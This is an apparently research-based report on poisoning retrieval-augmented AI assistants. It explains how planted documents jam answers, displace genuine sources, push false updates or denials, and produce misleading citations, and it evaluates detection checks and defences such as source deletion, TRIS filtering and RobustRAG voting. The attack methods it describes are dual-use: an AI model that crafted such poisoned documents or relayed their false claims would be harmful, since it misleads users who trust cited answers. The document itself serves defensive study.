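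A refusal is neither true nor false, so nobody can fact-check it. Shafran and colleagues add that models refuse often enough that another refusal looks normal. Zhang and colleagues expect users to blame vague answers on gaps in the corpus, and operators to be slow to suspect an attack. Even without an attack, models often give accurate but incomplete answers, according to evidence cited in *Beyond Relevance* (2026).

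Operators increasingly use a second language model as a judge, but judges are poor at noticing what is missing. In *AbsenceBench* (2025), models did badly at identifying text removed from a document, and did worse when less was missing. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested this on 500 pairs of clinical notes, in which one note was sound and the other had a single error. A judge read the consultation transcript and scored both notes. Counting ties as half, so that chance would be 50%, eight judge designs gave the flawed note the lower score in 79% to 94% of cases when the error was an addition or alteration, but in only 50% to 63% when a fact was missing.

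They attribute this weakness to the fact that an omission leaves no text for the judge to examine. Human reviewers may not share it. Fox and colleagues cite a study of AI-drafted messages to patients in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, though only a quarter to a third of the time.

### What each check can find

The table shows which routes each check can detect. The entries follow from how the checks work, and most of the supporting evidence comes from systems that were not under attack.

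| Check | Displacement | Disregard | Refusal | Soft failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the answer with key facts in the retrieved documents | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| List documents retrieved but unused | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Require disclosure of conflicts | No | Partly | No | No |
| Search the corpus for missing topics | Partly | No | No | No |
| Source deletion | Partly | Yes, unless planted documents agree | Yes, unless planted documents agree | Yes, unless planted documents agree |
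| Test questions with known answers | Tested questions only | Tested questions only | Tested questions only | Tested questions only |
| Track refusals by topic | No | No | Yes, if frequent | No |

### Comparing the answer with the retrieved documents

To check for key facts, an evaluator breaks the retrieved documents into separate facts that bear on the question and counts how many are in the answer. *CoverageBench* (2026) traces the method to TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, where these facts are known as nuggets. If $F_D$ is the set of key facts in all the retrieved documents and $F_A$ the set in the answer, coverage is

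$$\frac{|F_D \cap F_A|}{|F_D|}$$

Suppose the assistant has retrieved the three planted pages, the finance policy and the FAQ, and replies "30 days". The retrieved documents give two deadlines and the answer contains one, so coverage is one half and the check lists 60 days as missing. It does not list the sick-leave rule, because no retrieved document contains it, so an answer with both deadlines would have full coverage.

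This check works only if the model lists the facts first. When Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note, it flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of those without. A single prompt with the same steps flagged 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms. The best ordinary judge that gave a score flagged 8.3%, barely above its false alarm rate of 6.5%. Even the improved methods missed most omissions, and they failed when the missing fact was mentioned elsewhere in the note. Detecting omissions in RAG answers is probably harder, since the documents may contradict each other and some may contain text written to mislead the judge.

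Listing the documents that the system retrieved but did not use takes less work. In the Copilot experiment, such a list would have included Alice's memo. *Super Research* (2026) has a related measure that penalises a long report when it relies on one source throughout. The difficulty with a list of unused documents is that they are normal, as the results of Kim and colleagues show. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public AI search and research tools in August 2025, and most of the tools listed many sources that their answers never cited.

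| System | Listed sources never cited | One-sided answers to debate questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 0.0% | 54.7% |
| Gemini deep research | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 32.6% | 94.8% |
| GPT-5 web search | 51.7% | 69.7% |
| Perplexity deep research | 57.5% | 63.1% |
| YouChat deep research | 66.3% | 63.1% |

Outsiders also can't rely on the list of sources a product displays. *Evaluation Sheet for Deep Research* (2025) found that Google's research tool often omits sources it picked up along the way, and *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026) warns that displayed citations are not a complete record of retrieval. The operator needs the system's own log to see everything it retrieved.

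An operator can also require the model to report any conflict between the documents. The "30 days" reply would then give both deadlines with their sources. In the Copilot experiment, such an answer counted as a failed attack. Systems do not reliably report conflicts unprompted. The last column of the table gives the share of answers that argued only one side of a contested question, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Even the best system did so more than half the time. Debate questions only approximate a factual conflict between two documents, but the failure is similar.

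The requirement doesn't help when displacement has already removed one side of the conflict, and an instruction in a planted document may override it. It could also hide a soft failure, since a vague answer may refer to disagreements that don't exist. The requirement should therefore make the model name each document and describe its contents, so that a reader can check.

### Looking for what the system did not retrieve

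None of these comparisons can find a document that never reached the model. A partial remedy is to test whether the retrieved passages contain enough to answer the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (2026) tested this on invented news stories, which models could not know from training. Methods that used the generated answer scored 0.503 to 0.520 at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient, barely above the chance level of 0.5. A method that used only the question and the passages scored 0.773. This method could detect when irrelevant pages have displaced legitimate ones, but it would probably treat a planted page that gives a deadline as sufficient evidence.

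A more thorough method searches the corpus again. Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Re:CAP*, describe an audit developed at JPMorgan Chase for systems with many millions of passages:

1. A model lists the topics that the answer and the retrieved documents already cover.
2. It writes new questions about relevant topics that seem to be missing.
3. The system's own retriever runs those questions.
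4. A judge keeps only the documents that add something new, and the cycle repeats until nothing new turns up.

For the expenses question, a probe about late claims might retrieve the sick-leave rule, because the planted pages match the original question better than they match the probe. Joshi and colleagues came closest to testing this when they removed relevant passages from the retrieved set for 91 questions. The audit found at least 98% of those passages again. No planted documents were competing for places, so the figure is probably too high for a poisoned corpus.

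The audit can overlook suppressed documents because its judge discards any document it labels "contradictory". If the assistant has answered "30 days" and a probe finds the genuine 60-day policy, the judge may discard the document that the attack suppressed. An operator who wants to detect poisoning should keep contradictory documents and have someone read them. The audit also feeds retrieved text to language models, which exposes it to prompt injection.

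Gaps are too common to be evidence of an attack by themselves. On one benchmark of web searches, the audit found a gap for almost every question. Auditing a question takes 250 to 500 model calls and costs $0.59 to $2.05 on the public benchmarks, so Joshi and colleagues recommend auditing periodic samples rather than every answer.

### Rerunning the question without a document

Source deletion works best against refusals. A question counts as jammed if the system answers it without the planted document but not with it, and source deletion makes the same comparison. It could therefore expose every successful attack in the table of refusal rates, as long as the answers don't vary much from run to run. It also identifies the document responsible, because removing one of the four genuine documents would normally leave the refusal in place. Soft failure and disregard can be detected the same way,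 since the specific answer or the missing document comes back when the planted one is removed.

With $k = 5$ retrieved documents, removing each one in turn takes five extra runs. Removing each pair, in case two planted documents support the same answer, takes ten more.

To detect displacement by deleting documents, the operator must run the search again after each deletion so that the next document moves up. If the system merely drops a page from the prompt and answers from the other four, the missing material cannot return. In the example with three planted pages, one deletion brings back the guide to the form and two bring back the sick-leave rule. But this happens whichever documents the operator deletes, genuine or planted, so it reveals the missing material without showing which documents displaced it. A larger $k$ reveals the same material with fewer searches. At $k = 8$, a single search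 returns all five original documents.

### Test questions with known answers

An operator can keep a list of questions, along with the facts a good answer to each must contain, and regularly ask the system those questions. This is the only check here that can detect all four routes, because the correct answer does not depend on what the system retrieved. If the operator also knows which documents hold the answer, it can give them to the model directly, as *VELD-QA* does. If the answer then becomes correct, the original failure was probably in retrieval.

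Kim and colleagues ran a large evaluation of this type, with 1,925 must-have statements for the 200 medical questions. Even with no attacker involved, the 16 passages retrieved for each question together supported only 33% of the statements. An operator therefore can't infer much from a low score without an earlier score to compare it with. A sudden drop on one question is more informative.

The reference answers need checking. Fox and colleagues audited 98 clinician-written notes that other researchers had used as the standard of correctness, and found that every note had at least one material discrepancy with the consultation. A company's reference answers also go out of date when its policies change.

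The bigger limitation is that each test question checks only its own answer. In the experiments by Shafran and colleagues, the retriever never returned a planted document for any question other than its target. Even rewording the target question cut the jamming rate to 16% or less. So a test question about hotel rates would not reveal that someone has blocked the answer to a question about deadlines, and a test question about deadlines might not reveal it if users word theirs differently. The list should draw on questions that people ask, in several wordings.

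Rewording the question can also serve as a quick check on a suspicious refusal, but it produces false alarms. Even without an attack, between 5% and 14% of reworded questions failed to get an answer that the original question had received. Rewording would rarely reveal a soft failure, because on one set of questions it reduced the rate of vague answers only from 97% to 91%.

### Counting refusals and vague answers

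Operators can count refusals by topic and look for a rise. They first need to know how often the clean system refuses, which varies a lot by collection. Suo and colleagues found that, before their attack, the system left 13% of questions unanswered in two collections and 43% in HotpotQA.

Suppose a topic receives 100 questions a month and the normal refusal rate is 13%. If the questions are independent, the standard deviation is

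$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.13 \times 0.87} \approx 3.4$$

so about 20 refusals in a month would stand out. An attack on the whole topic would be obvious. But if someone silences one question that accounts for five of the 100, it adds at most five refusals to the expected 13, and the total still looks ordinary. It is more sensitive to record individual questions and flag any that the system used to answer and now refuses.

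The count also depends on recognising refusals, which models word in many ways. Shafran and colleagues had to combine a language model with a search for a stock phrase to detect them. Vague answers need a separate test because refusal classifiers don't flag them. For example, *The Coverage Illusion* (2026), a study of the question-answering system of the Danish encyclopedia lex.dk, instructs a judge to check that an answer addresses every key part of the question and to mark down missing, vague or indirect responses. Such a judge would probably catch an answer that says only that deadlines depend on several factors. Its verdict would not show whether a planted document caused the vagueness or the corpus has no answer, so the operator would still have to look at the retrieved documents and try removing them.

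## How does a poisoned document become the whole answer, and how can that be caught?

For the assistant to reply "30 days" and nothing else, the planted page has to reach the model, and the model has to answer from it rather than from the finance policy. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *PoisonedRAG*, formalized these two conditions and tested them on collections of millions of texts. The texts they planted contained false statements but no instructions.

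### Two conditions for a successful attack

Let $D$ be the clean corpus, $\Gamma$ the set of planted documents, and $R(q, D \cup \Gamma)$ the top-k documents for question $q$ once the planted ones are in place. A planted document $p$ meets the retrieval condition if it is among those top-k documents:

$$p \in R(q, D \cup \Gamma)$$

It meets the generation condition if the model gives the attacker's answer $a^*$ when $p$ is the only document it reads:

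$$\mathrm{LLM}(q, \{p\}) = a^*$$

What the attacker wants is the answer $a^*$ when the model reads the whole top-k. Over $M$ targeted questions, the attack success rate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}\left[\mathrm{LLM}\big(q_i,\, R(q_i, D\cup\Gamma)\big) = a_i^*\right]$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the attack on that question succeeds and 0 if it fails. Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee success, because the generation condition leaves out the other documents. A planted page may produce "30 days" when the model reads it alone and still lose to the finance policy when the model reads both.

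In their main experiment, Zou and colleagues took 100 questions from each of three public collections, chose a wrong answer to each question and planted five short texts supporting it. The system retrieved five texts ($k = 5$) and passed them to PaLM 2, a Google model. The attacker could not read the corpus or query the retriever or the model.

| Collection | Genuine texts | Correct answers before the attack | Attack success rate |
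|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2.7 million | 70% | 97% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5.2 million | 80% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8.8 million | 83% | 91% |

Seven other models, including GPT-4, gave the attacker's answer to between 88% and 98% of the questions. Some targets were probably easy, since the system got 17% to 30% of the questions wrong before the attack.

Comparisons with simpler attacks show that both conditions matter. Texts that only resembled the question always reached the top five, but the model gave the attacker's chosen answer at most 6% of the time. False statements written without regard to retrieval filled about half of the top five on Natural Questions and succeeded on 69% of questions. On HotpotQA they filled nearly every place and succeeded every time. An honest mistake about exactly the topic a user asks about might therefore do as much damage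 as a deliberate attack.

The headline figures show that a handful of planted texts can fill most of the top-k results from a very large corpus. They show less about how a model responds to a mix of true and false documents, because about 96% of the texts retrieved for Natural Questions were planted. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, which brought in more genuine ones, the attack succeeded less often. With $k = 50$ and about 10% of the retrieved texts planted, it still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

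The damage was also narrow. Among 1,000 untargeted questions, the system retrieved a planted text for 0.3%, and no answers changed. An operator who monitors only the system's average accuracy would not notice an attack like this.

### How models weigh conflicting documents

When planted texts fill only part of the top-k, the answer depends on how the model weighs them against the genuine ones. Naphade (2026) studied this in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* with 1,635 yes-or-no questions that web pages answer differently, such as whether nuclear power is renewable. In one experiment, four models each received up to ten documents that all contradicted the answer the model had given from memory. The documents were either distinct sources or reworded versions of a single source.

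| Model | Changed its answer after distinct sources | Changed its answer after reworded copies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

Every model changed its answer more often when given copies of one article than when given independent sources, even though ten copies are hardly better evidence than one. For Llama-3.1-70B, independent sources were more effective when there were only one or two documents, but copies became more effective as the number grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, in which people find a statement more believable after hearing it several times. This effect of repetition helps explain why five planted texts are so much more effective than one in the PoisonedRAG attack.

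Repetition mattered less when the context started with one document on each side of a disagreement. The models then changed their answers much less often, and distinct sources counted for more than copies for Llama-3.1-70B. In smaller models, copies sometimes kept their advantage. An attacker who pushes the finance policy out of the top five therefore removes both the correct deadline and the conflict that might have made the model more cautious.

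Document order had a small effect. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer when the document supporting that answer came first. Step-by-step reasoning after the first answer shifted the models' probabilities by less than half a percentage point on average, so such reasoning does not show that the model weighed the evidence any better.

The experiment used contested questions, and Naphade removed web addresses and publication dates from the documents, so it can't show how much a claimed author or date would matter. Studies of attacks with a single planted document give a better idea.

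### When one document is enough

In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues (2025) planted only one document per question, so the attack could not rely on repetition. Their attack, AuthChain, presents the false answer as recent and endorsed by a suitable institution. Its average success rate across six models was 87.0% on HotpotQA, 81.5% on MS-MARCO and 77.8% on Natural Questions. PoisonedRAG's success rate, also with one document, was 22 to 37 percentage points lower.

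Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026), in *DenialRAG*, compared five single-document attacks on eight models. One was CorruptRAG, from *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), which uses a document saying that the correct answer used to be true but is now outdated. Their own attack, DenialRAG, uses a document that names the correct answer and dismisses it as a misconception. They tested only questions that the system had answered correctly with the clean corpus, and the system retrieved five documents for each question. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates across the three question sets for five of the models.

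| What the planted document does | Mistral-7B | GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the false answer (PoisonedRAG) | 61–73% | 25–44% | 40–66% | 30–46% | 35–49% |
| Claims authority (AuthChain) | 81–87% | 38–67% | 57–72% | 29–47% | 36–49% |
| Calls the correct answer outdated (CorruptRAG) | 70–85% | 36–57% | 80–91% | 69–91% | 46–60% |
| Denies the correct answer (DenialRAG) | 86–94% | 41–61% | 62–77% | 31–44% | 48–60% |
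| Gives an instruction | 41–57% | 36–59% | 91–99% | 53–57% | 34–43% |

Newer models were sometimes easier to mislead. GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-4o against every attack, and GPT-5.5 improved on GPT-5.2, but only slightly against claims that the correct answer was outdated. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a model can use its parametric memory to reject a direct contradiction more easily than an update. A model may remember who ran a company when its training ended, but its memory can't show whether the company has since replaced that person. This explanation fits the results, though the researchers did not test it directly. It also suggests a difficult trade-off between resisting false updates and accepting true ones, because people use RAG largely so that new documents can override what the model remembers.

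Some of these rates may be too high because the scoring counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the reply, even if the reply mentions it only to reject it. Zou and colleagues compared this method with human judgement on older models and found similar results, but newer models may be more likely to discuss both the correct and the false answer. None of the eight models in the comparison belongs to the GPT-6, Claude or Gemini families, so the rates are weak evidence about the strongest models of late 2026.

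Planted documents succeeded more often when they mentioned the correct answer and denied it, even though the mention could have reminded the model of what it knows. When Zhurekbay and colleagues removed the denial from their documents and left the rest, the success rate fell by 17 percentage points on average over four models.

Genuine documents did little to protect two small models from the denial. With 19 genuine documents beside the planted one, the attack succeeded on 93% of Natural Questions queries for Mistral-7B and 83% for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 87% and 86% when the planted document was alone. The planted document's position among five documents also made little difference.

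*ToxicRAG* combines an invented reason for a change with claimed agreement among several authorities, and succeeded on 61% to 91% of questions. On Natural Questions, a planted document ranked first for 47% of questions with ToxicRAG and 90% with the one-document version of PoisonedRAG, but ToxicRAG succeeded on 86% to 91% of questions and PoisonedRAG on 30% to 46%. The ranking figures include documents planted for other questions, but they suggest that once a document is in the top-k, ranking first matters less than having persuasive content. The experiment used four small models, and its version of Natural Questions had at most 127 genuine passages instead of 2.7 million, which makes retrieval far easier.

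### What changes the odds

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) tested models on health questions, using documents that expert assessors had labelled as helpful or harmful, along with misleading documents written by a language model. The models received the documents directly, so the results don't depend on a retriever. Misleading documents made the answers agree much less often with the medical evidence, but the drop was smaller when helpful documents were also present.

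This seems to conflict with the DenialRAG result, where 19 genuine documents barely helped. The difference may be that a helpful health document supports the right answer, whereas many of the 20 documents closest to a trivia question may not answer it at all. Amirshahi and colleagues also found that models resisted false claims about COVID-19 better than other health misinformation, possibly because of safety training. If so, less-publicised topics would be more exposed.

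Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested one attack on 432 combinations of design choices. They used regression to estimate how much each choice changed the attack success rate.

| Change to the system | Change in attack success rate |
|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b writes the answers instead of Llama 4 Scout | +16.9 points |
| A second database is also poisoned | +6.2 points |
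| The system searches two databases instead of one | −4.4 points |
| Vector retrieval replaces keyword retrieval (BM25) | −7.3 points |
| Graph-based retrieval replaces keyword retrieval | −14.3 points |

The choice of model mattered most. gpt-oss-120b was less likely than Llama 4 Scout to decline to answer, and it also gave fewer correct answers. Chunk size and overlap had little effect within the range tested.

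Keyword retrieval was the most exposed method in this experiment, where the planted documents repeated words from the question. But in the 2023 study by Zhong and colleagues, the keyword retriever BM25 never returned the planted passages, which were garbled strings designed for vector retrievers. An operator therefore can't choose a safe retriever without knowing what kind of attack to expect.

Retrieving more documents can help or hinder a poisoning attack. Pereira and colleagues found that raising the number of retrieved documents, $k$, from two to five made a planted document about nine points more likely to reach the model, whereas Zou and colleagues found that raising $k$ above five reduced the attack's success. A longer list gives planted documents more chances to get in, but once they are all in, every further place goes to a genuine document.

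### Why a groundedness check passes the false answer

The planted page supports the reply "30 days", so the reply passes a groundedness check. An attacker who meets the two conditions of Zou and colleagues usually needs to do nothing more to get this result.

Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026), in *TRIS*, also argue that merely comparing the output with its evidence can't stop planted text from dominating retrieval. They infer this from how such checks work and don't measure it, but the reasoning is hard to dispute. A groundedness check is built to find claims the model invented, and here the claims come from the planted text.

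The check can even reject a correct answer. Zou and colleagues use the example of planted texts that name Tim Cook as the chief executive of OpenAI. If such texts fill the top five results and the model answers "Sam Altman" from memory, the check rejects that answer because no retrieved document supports it. A system that keeps generating answers until one passes would then push the model towards the false one.

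An operator could tighten the check so that an answer fails if any retrieved document contradicts it. The "30 days" reply would then fail if the finance policy is in the top five, but pass if planted pages had pushed the policy out. Even when the stricter check works, it shows only that two documents disagree, so the correct answer, "60 days", would also fail.

Asking the model to explain itself doesn't solve the problem either. Naphade asked Llama-3.1-70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then removed each document in turn to check. The model named the right one for only 26% of questions. With about nine documents per question, a random guess would have been right roughly 11% of the time.

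A check can identify which side is false only if it has information that the attacker didn't supply. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested five published defences, most of which use such information. The table gives the lowest and highest attack success rates across all five attacks and three question sets.

| Defence | Mistral-7B | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41–94% | 40–99% | 34–60% |
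| Reword the question before searching | 32–95% | 34–99% | 28–54% |
| Tell the model to be sceptical of the documents | 45–92% | 13–37% | 4–28% |
| Group the passages and drop inconsistent ones | 40–78% | 32–87% | 17–45% |
| Compare the passages with the model's memory | 19–86% | 4–12% | 26–62% |
| Answer from separate groups of passages, then vote | 14–39% | 8–37% | 3–17% |

Rewording the question hardly helped, probably because a planted document on the right topic stays relevant however the user words the question. Zou and colleagues had similarly found that, with five planted texts, rewording reduced the attack's success rate on Natural Questions only from 97% to 87%.

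Zhurekbay and colleagues measured only whether the false answer appeared, so a defence could score well in the table by making the system refuse or give a different wrong answer. They also left GPT-5.5 out of this part of the study.

### Comparison with parametric memory

The AstuteRAG defence asks the model to combine the retrieved passages with what it learned in training before it answers. On GPT-5.2, it cut the success rate of the attack that calls the correct answer outdated from 80–91% to 4–8%, so the model could reject false updates when the system made it draw on its training first. The defence made almost no difference on DeepSeek-V4-flash, and on Mistral-7B the denial attack still succeeded on at least 75% of questions. An operator would therefore have to test the defence on the model in use.

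The test questions favour this method because they come from public collections. A large model has probably learned many of the answers in training, but it can't have learned private facts such as one firm's expenses deadline. Bin Munir and colleagues tried a similar check on ten questions about events after the model's training ended. The check could not classify any of the documents and kept them all. This is better than deleting genuine documents at random, but it gave no protection on the questions for which people most need retrieval.

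A check that relies on the model's memory can instead reject accurate documents. If a model learned that a national tax deadline is in April and the government moves it to May, a genuine notice of the change looks just like a planted one. Bin Munir and colleagues allow for this by keeping a document that contradicts the model's memory if it contains evidence of a legitimate update. But the attacks that performed best on GPT-5.5 supply what looks like such evidence. The researchers tested their check only against PoisonedRAG-style documents, so we don't know how well it would handle false updates.

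### Independent confirmation

Another way to test an answer is to look for it in a collection the attacker can't write to. Pereira and colleagues tried this with a second database that was a copy of the first. The system gave more correct answers when the copy stayed clean, but lost much of that benefit when the copy was poisoned too.

Confirmation of an answer has to come from outside the poisoned corpus. Zou and colleagues also attacked a system that checks claims by retrieving texts and deciding whether they support or refute the claim. With five planted texts per claim, the system gave the attacker's verdict 97% of the time. A firm would have the same weakness if it verified its assistant's answers with a second assistant that searched the same folder.

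A simple calculation shows why independence matters. Suppose there is a 5% chance that any one source is corrupted. If two sources are independent, the chance that both are corrupted is

$$0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$$

or 0.25%. If the second source copied the first, the chance is still 5%, because an error in the first is automatically in both.

Software cannot easily tell copies from independent sources. Zou and colleagues tried removing identical texts, but this had no effect because each planted text was worded differently. Naphade recommends a stricter filter that removes texts making the same claim in different words, but this could also remove honest sources that agree. To tell copies from independent sources, the operator needs to know who wrote each document and what the writer relied on.

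Many facts have only one original source. The finance policy and the expenses FAQ both give 60 days, but the person who wrote the FAQ probably took the figure from the policy. Many sites may repeat news of an event that happened an hour ago, but it may all come from one eyewitness. In such cases, a lack of independent confirmation is normal, not evidence that the answer is false.

### Filtering the retrieved text

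Filters check documents for signs of manipulation before the model reads them. Perplexity is a poor sign of these attacks because a language model usually writes the planted text. Zou and colleagues could not catch most of their planted texts by perplexity without also rejecting a large share of genuine ones. Chang and colleagues' AuthChain documents were even more natural, with an average perplexity of 33, compared with 70 for PoisonedRAG-style documents.

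Bin Munir and colleagues built a filter, TRIS, that combines three tests:

1. A second embedding model sorts the retrieved documents into groups, and the filter keeps only the largest group.
2. The filter rejects any document whose opening words nearly repeat the question.
3. A language model compares each remaining document with its own memory. This test is slow, so by default it runs only when the first two disagree.

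With 50 retrieved documents and five planted texts per question, the filter gave these results with GPT-3.5:

| | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success without the filter | 67% | 87% | 64% |
| Attack success with the filter | 3% | 14% | 4% |
| Correct answers under attack, without the filter | 33% | 13% | 32% |
| Correct answers under attack, with the filter | 74% | 58% | 76% |
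| Correct answers with no attack and no filter | 76% | 74% | 82% |

Most of the improvement came from the second test, which alone reduced the success rate on Natural Questions from 67% to 4%. This test doesn't depend on what the model knows, so it can protect answers about recent events. On the ten questions about events after training, the first two tests removed all 30 planted texts.

But the second test looks for planted texts that closely repeat the question, and attackers can write texts that don't. The test removed almost none of those texts, and the retriever still ranked nearly all of them in its top 50. The attack then succeeded on 32% of Natural Questions with the first two tests, and on 15% with the memory check added. The memory check added 16 to 19 seconds per question, compared with about a third of a second for the rest of the filter.

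The filter also needs a long list of documents. At $k = 5$, a common setting, the attack succeeded on 85% to 93% of questions despite the filter. Bin Munir and colleagues attribute this to unreliable grouping when there are so few documents. A simpler reason may be that five planted texts can fill all five places, in which case the largest group is a planted one.

Documents like those of AuthChain or DenialRAG are a harder case than the one in this experiment. A lone planted text among 50 retrieved documents never succeeded on Natural Questions, even without the filter, so the experiment can't show whether TRIS would stop a single document that is persuasive by itself. TRIS's first test could also remove the only genuine document on an obscure point if that document doesn't resemble the others.

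### Signals inside the model

*RevPRAG* (2024) looks for poisoning in the model's activations, the internal values the model computes while processing text. A planted document that overrides what the model learned in training may change these values even if the answer reads normally. Zhurekbay and colleagues cite work suggesting that the choice between a document and memory can form in a model's inner layers before the model writes any words, which makes such a signal plausible.

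This method needs access to the model's internals, which a firm that rents a commercial model usually doesn't have. It may also be weakest on new and obscure facts. If the model never learned the expenses deadline, a false one has no stored answer to override, and the activations may look the same as they would for a true one.

### Answering from each document separately

When a model reads all the documents together, one persuasive document can affect how the model treats the rest. The RobustRAG defence prevents this by splitting the retrieved documents into groups, getting an answer from each group separately and combining the answers. In the simplest version, every document is its own group and the most common answer wins, so a planted document gets only one vote, however authoritative it sounds.

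The results on GPT-5.2 fit this explanation. Without a defence, the five attacks succeeded on 55% to 92% of Natural Questions, depending on what the planted document claimed. With RobustRAG, they succeeded on 15% to 21%, and the persuasive attacks lost nearly all their advantage over a bare false statement.

Suppose the system retrieves ten documents. The table shows the vote when three are poisoned, when six are poisoned, and when most of the genuine documents don't answer the question.

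| Retrieved documents | Votes for the true answer | Votes for the false answer | No answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 poisoned, all 7 genuine ones answer | 7 | 3 | 0 | True |
| 6 poisoned, all 4 genuine ones answer | 4 | 6 | 0 | False |
| 3 poisoned, 2 of 7 genuine ones answer | 2 | 3 | 5 | False |

With three poisoned documents, the vote gives a clear and correct result. With six, it reliably gives the false one, and an operator may be more confident in it because six documents appear to agree. The last row matters most in practice because it has the same number of poisoned documents as the first, so the result depends on how many genuine documents answer the question.

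More generally, let $v$ be the number of retrieved documents that would vote for the true answer in the clean corpus. In the worst case, each of $m$ planted documents pushes out one of these and adds a vote for the false answer. The true answer is then certain to win only if

$$v - m > m, \quad\text{that is,}\quad m < \frac{v}{2}$$

If all ten documents give the true answer, the vote can withstand four planted ones. In the expenses example, only the finance policy and the FAQ give the deadline, so $v = 2$ and the guarantee doesn't cover even one planted page. The actual result depends on which pages the planted ones displace. One planted page displaces only the page on hotel rates, so 60 days still wins by two votes to one. Three planted pages win by three votes to two.

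An operator can require a larger majority, such as two thirds of the votes. The system would then decline to answer, rather than answer falsely, when six of ten documents are poisoned. However, this would also make it easier for attackers to stop the system from answering.

Voting also works badly when the answer is spread over several documents. HotpotQA questions often need facts from two pages, so neither page alone gives the answer. This may be why the attacks still succeeded on 32% to 37% of HotpotQA questions for GPT-5.2 with RobustRAG, about twice the rate on Natural Questions.

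How much the method reduces accuracy is uncertain. Bin Munir and colleagues ran a simplified version of RobustRAG that answered 5% of HotpotQA questions correctly under attack. A smaller run with the same voting rule gave 53%, and they could not explain the difference. With a better voting threshold, accuracy was 67% on HotpotQA and 37% on Natural Questions, but each figure comes from only 30 questions. The method also needed 31 to 36 model calls per question.

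New facts are the hardest case for a vote, because it rejects any update that older documents outnumber, whether the update is true or false. Suppose the firm really does shorten its deadline to 45 days and updates the finance policy, while the FAQ, an old newsletter and a training handout still give 60. The old deadline wins three to one, and the vote will keep returning the wrong answer until someone corrects the older documents.

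For a private fact like this one, the firm can decide in advance which document is authoritative. If the system always fetches the finance policy for questions about expenses, a planted page elsewhere in the folder can't displace it, and the operator can have the system reject any deadline that differs from the policy's. The protection then depends on who can edit the policy, and access to one document is easier to control than access to an entire folder. This doesn't work on the open web, where most questions have no single authoritative document.

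## How does a false claim come to be credited to a trustworthy source?

If the assistant replies "30 days" and links to the planted page, an employee who opens the link may be suspicious of the unfamiliar page. The assistant could instead link to the finance policy, which is the document the employee would have used to check the answer. Someone who recognises the policy's title but doesn't read it will probably believe the claim.

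### Six kinds of misleading citation

Some misleading citations fall outside the definition of false source attribution. MITRE's *Citations*, the ATLAS entry on manipulated citations, divides the subject differently, into three variants: giving the wrong citation, making up a new one, and correctly citing data that the attacker provided. The table compares the two approaches, again using a false deadline of 30 days.

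| Kind | Example | False attribution? | MITRE's variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No citation | "30 days", with no link | No | None |
| Dead link | "30 days", linked to a planted page that someone has since deleted | No, if the page gave 30 days | Right citation, attacker's data |
| Invented source | "30 days", citing a travel circular that never existed | Yes | Made-up citation |
| Accurate citation of a poisoned document | "30 days", linked to the planted page | No | Right citation, attacker's data |
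| Poisoned document that invokes experts | "30 days, according to the finance director", linked to the planted page | Yes, if the director never said so | Right citation, attacker's data |
| Trusted source that does not say it | "30 days", linked to the finance policy | Yes | Wrong citation |

Copilot produced the first two kinds in the ConfusedPilot experiment. A missing citation probably falls outside MITRE's entry because the entry covers manipulation that makes an answer look trustworthy.

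An invented source is easy to expose if nothing of that name exists. But in a separate ATLAS entry, MITRE describes attackers who set up a real website or other entity under a name that a model has invented, so that the reference leads to something they control. Different models can invent the same names, so one such page may reach users of several products.

When an answer accurately cites a poisoned document, the error is in the document, not the citation. *Learning to Generate Answers with Citations via Factual Consistency Models* (2024), which presents a method for improving citations, warns that citations can create a false sense of trust in such cases.

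The AuthChain and ToxicRAG attacks put claims of institutional support into planted documents to persuade the model. If the model repeats such a claim, it can persuade the reader too. Suppose a planted page falsely says that the finance director set a deadline. An answer that repeats this and links to the page identifies its source document correctly but falsely credits the deadline to the director. Opening the link doesn't expose the error, because the page makes the same claim.

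The last kind is the hardest for a reader to suspect, and it also occurs without an attacker. *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) reports an example from a Google AI summary about vaccines. The summary said that a booster every ten years was recommended for ages 19 to 26, but the article it cited recommends the booster for a much wider age range.

*CiteShade* (Guo, 2026), a study of attacks on citations, says that MITRE's entry includes a fourth variant, authority bias, but MITRE's July 2026 data lists only the three in the table. The case of invoked experts is closest to what Guo seems to mean by authority bias. MITRE's scheme puts that case in the same category as any other accurate citation of a poisoned document.

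The entry belongs to a broader ATLAS technique, *LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation*, which also covers altered links and document details such as titles. MITRE defines the technique as attackers using prompts to manipulate these parts of the response. This definition is too narrow, since Guo's experiment shows that a planted document can lead to a false citation without containing any instruction.

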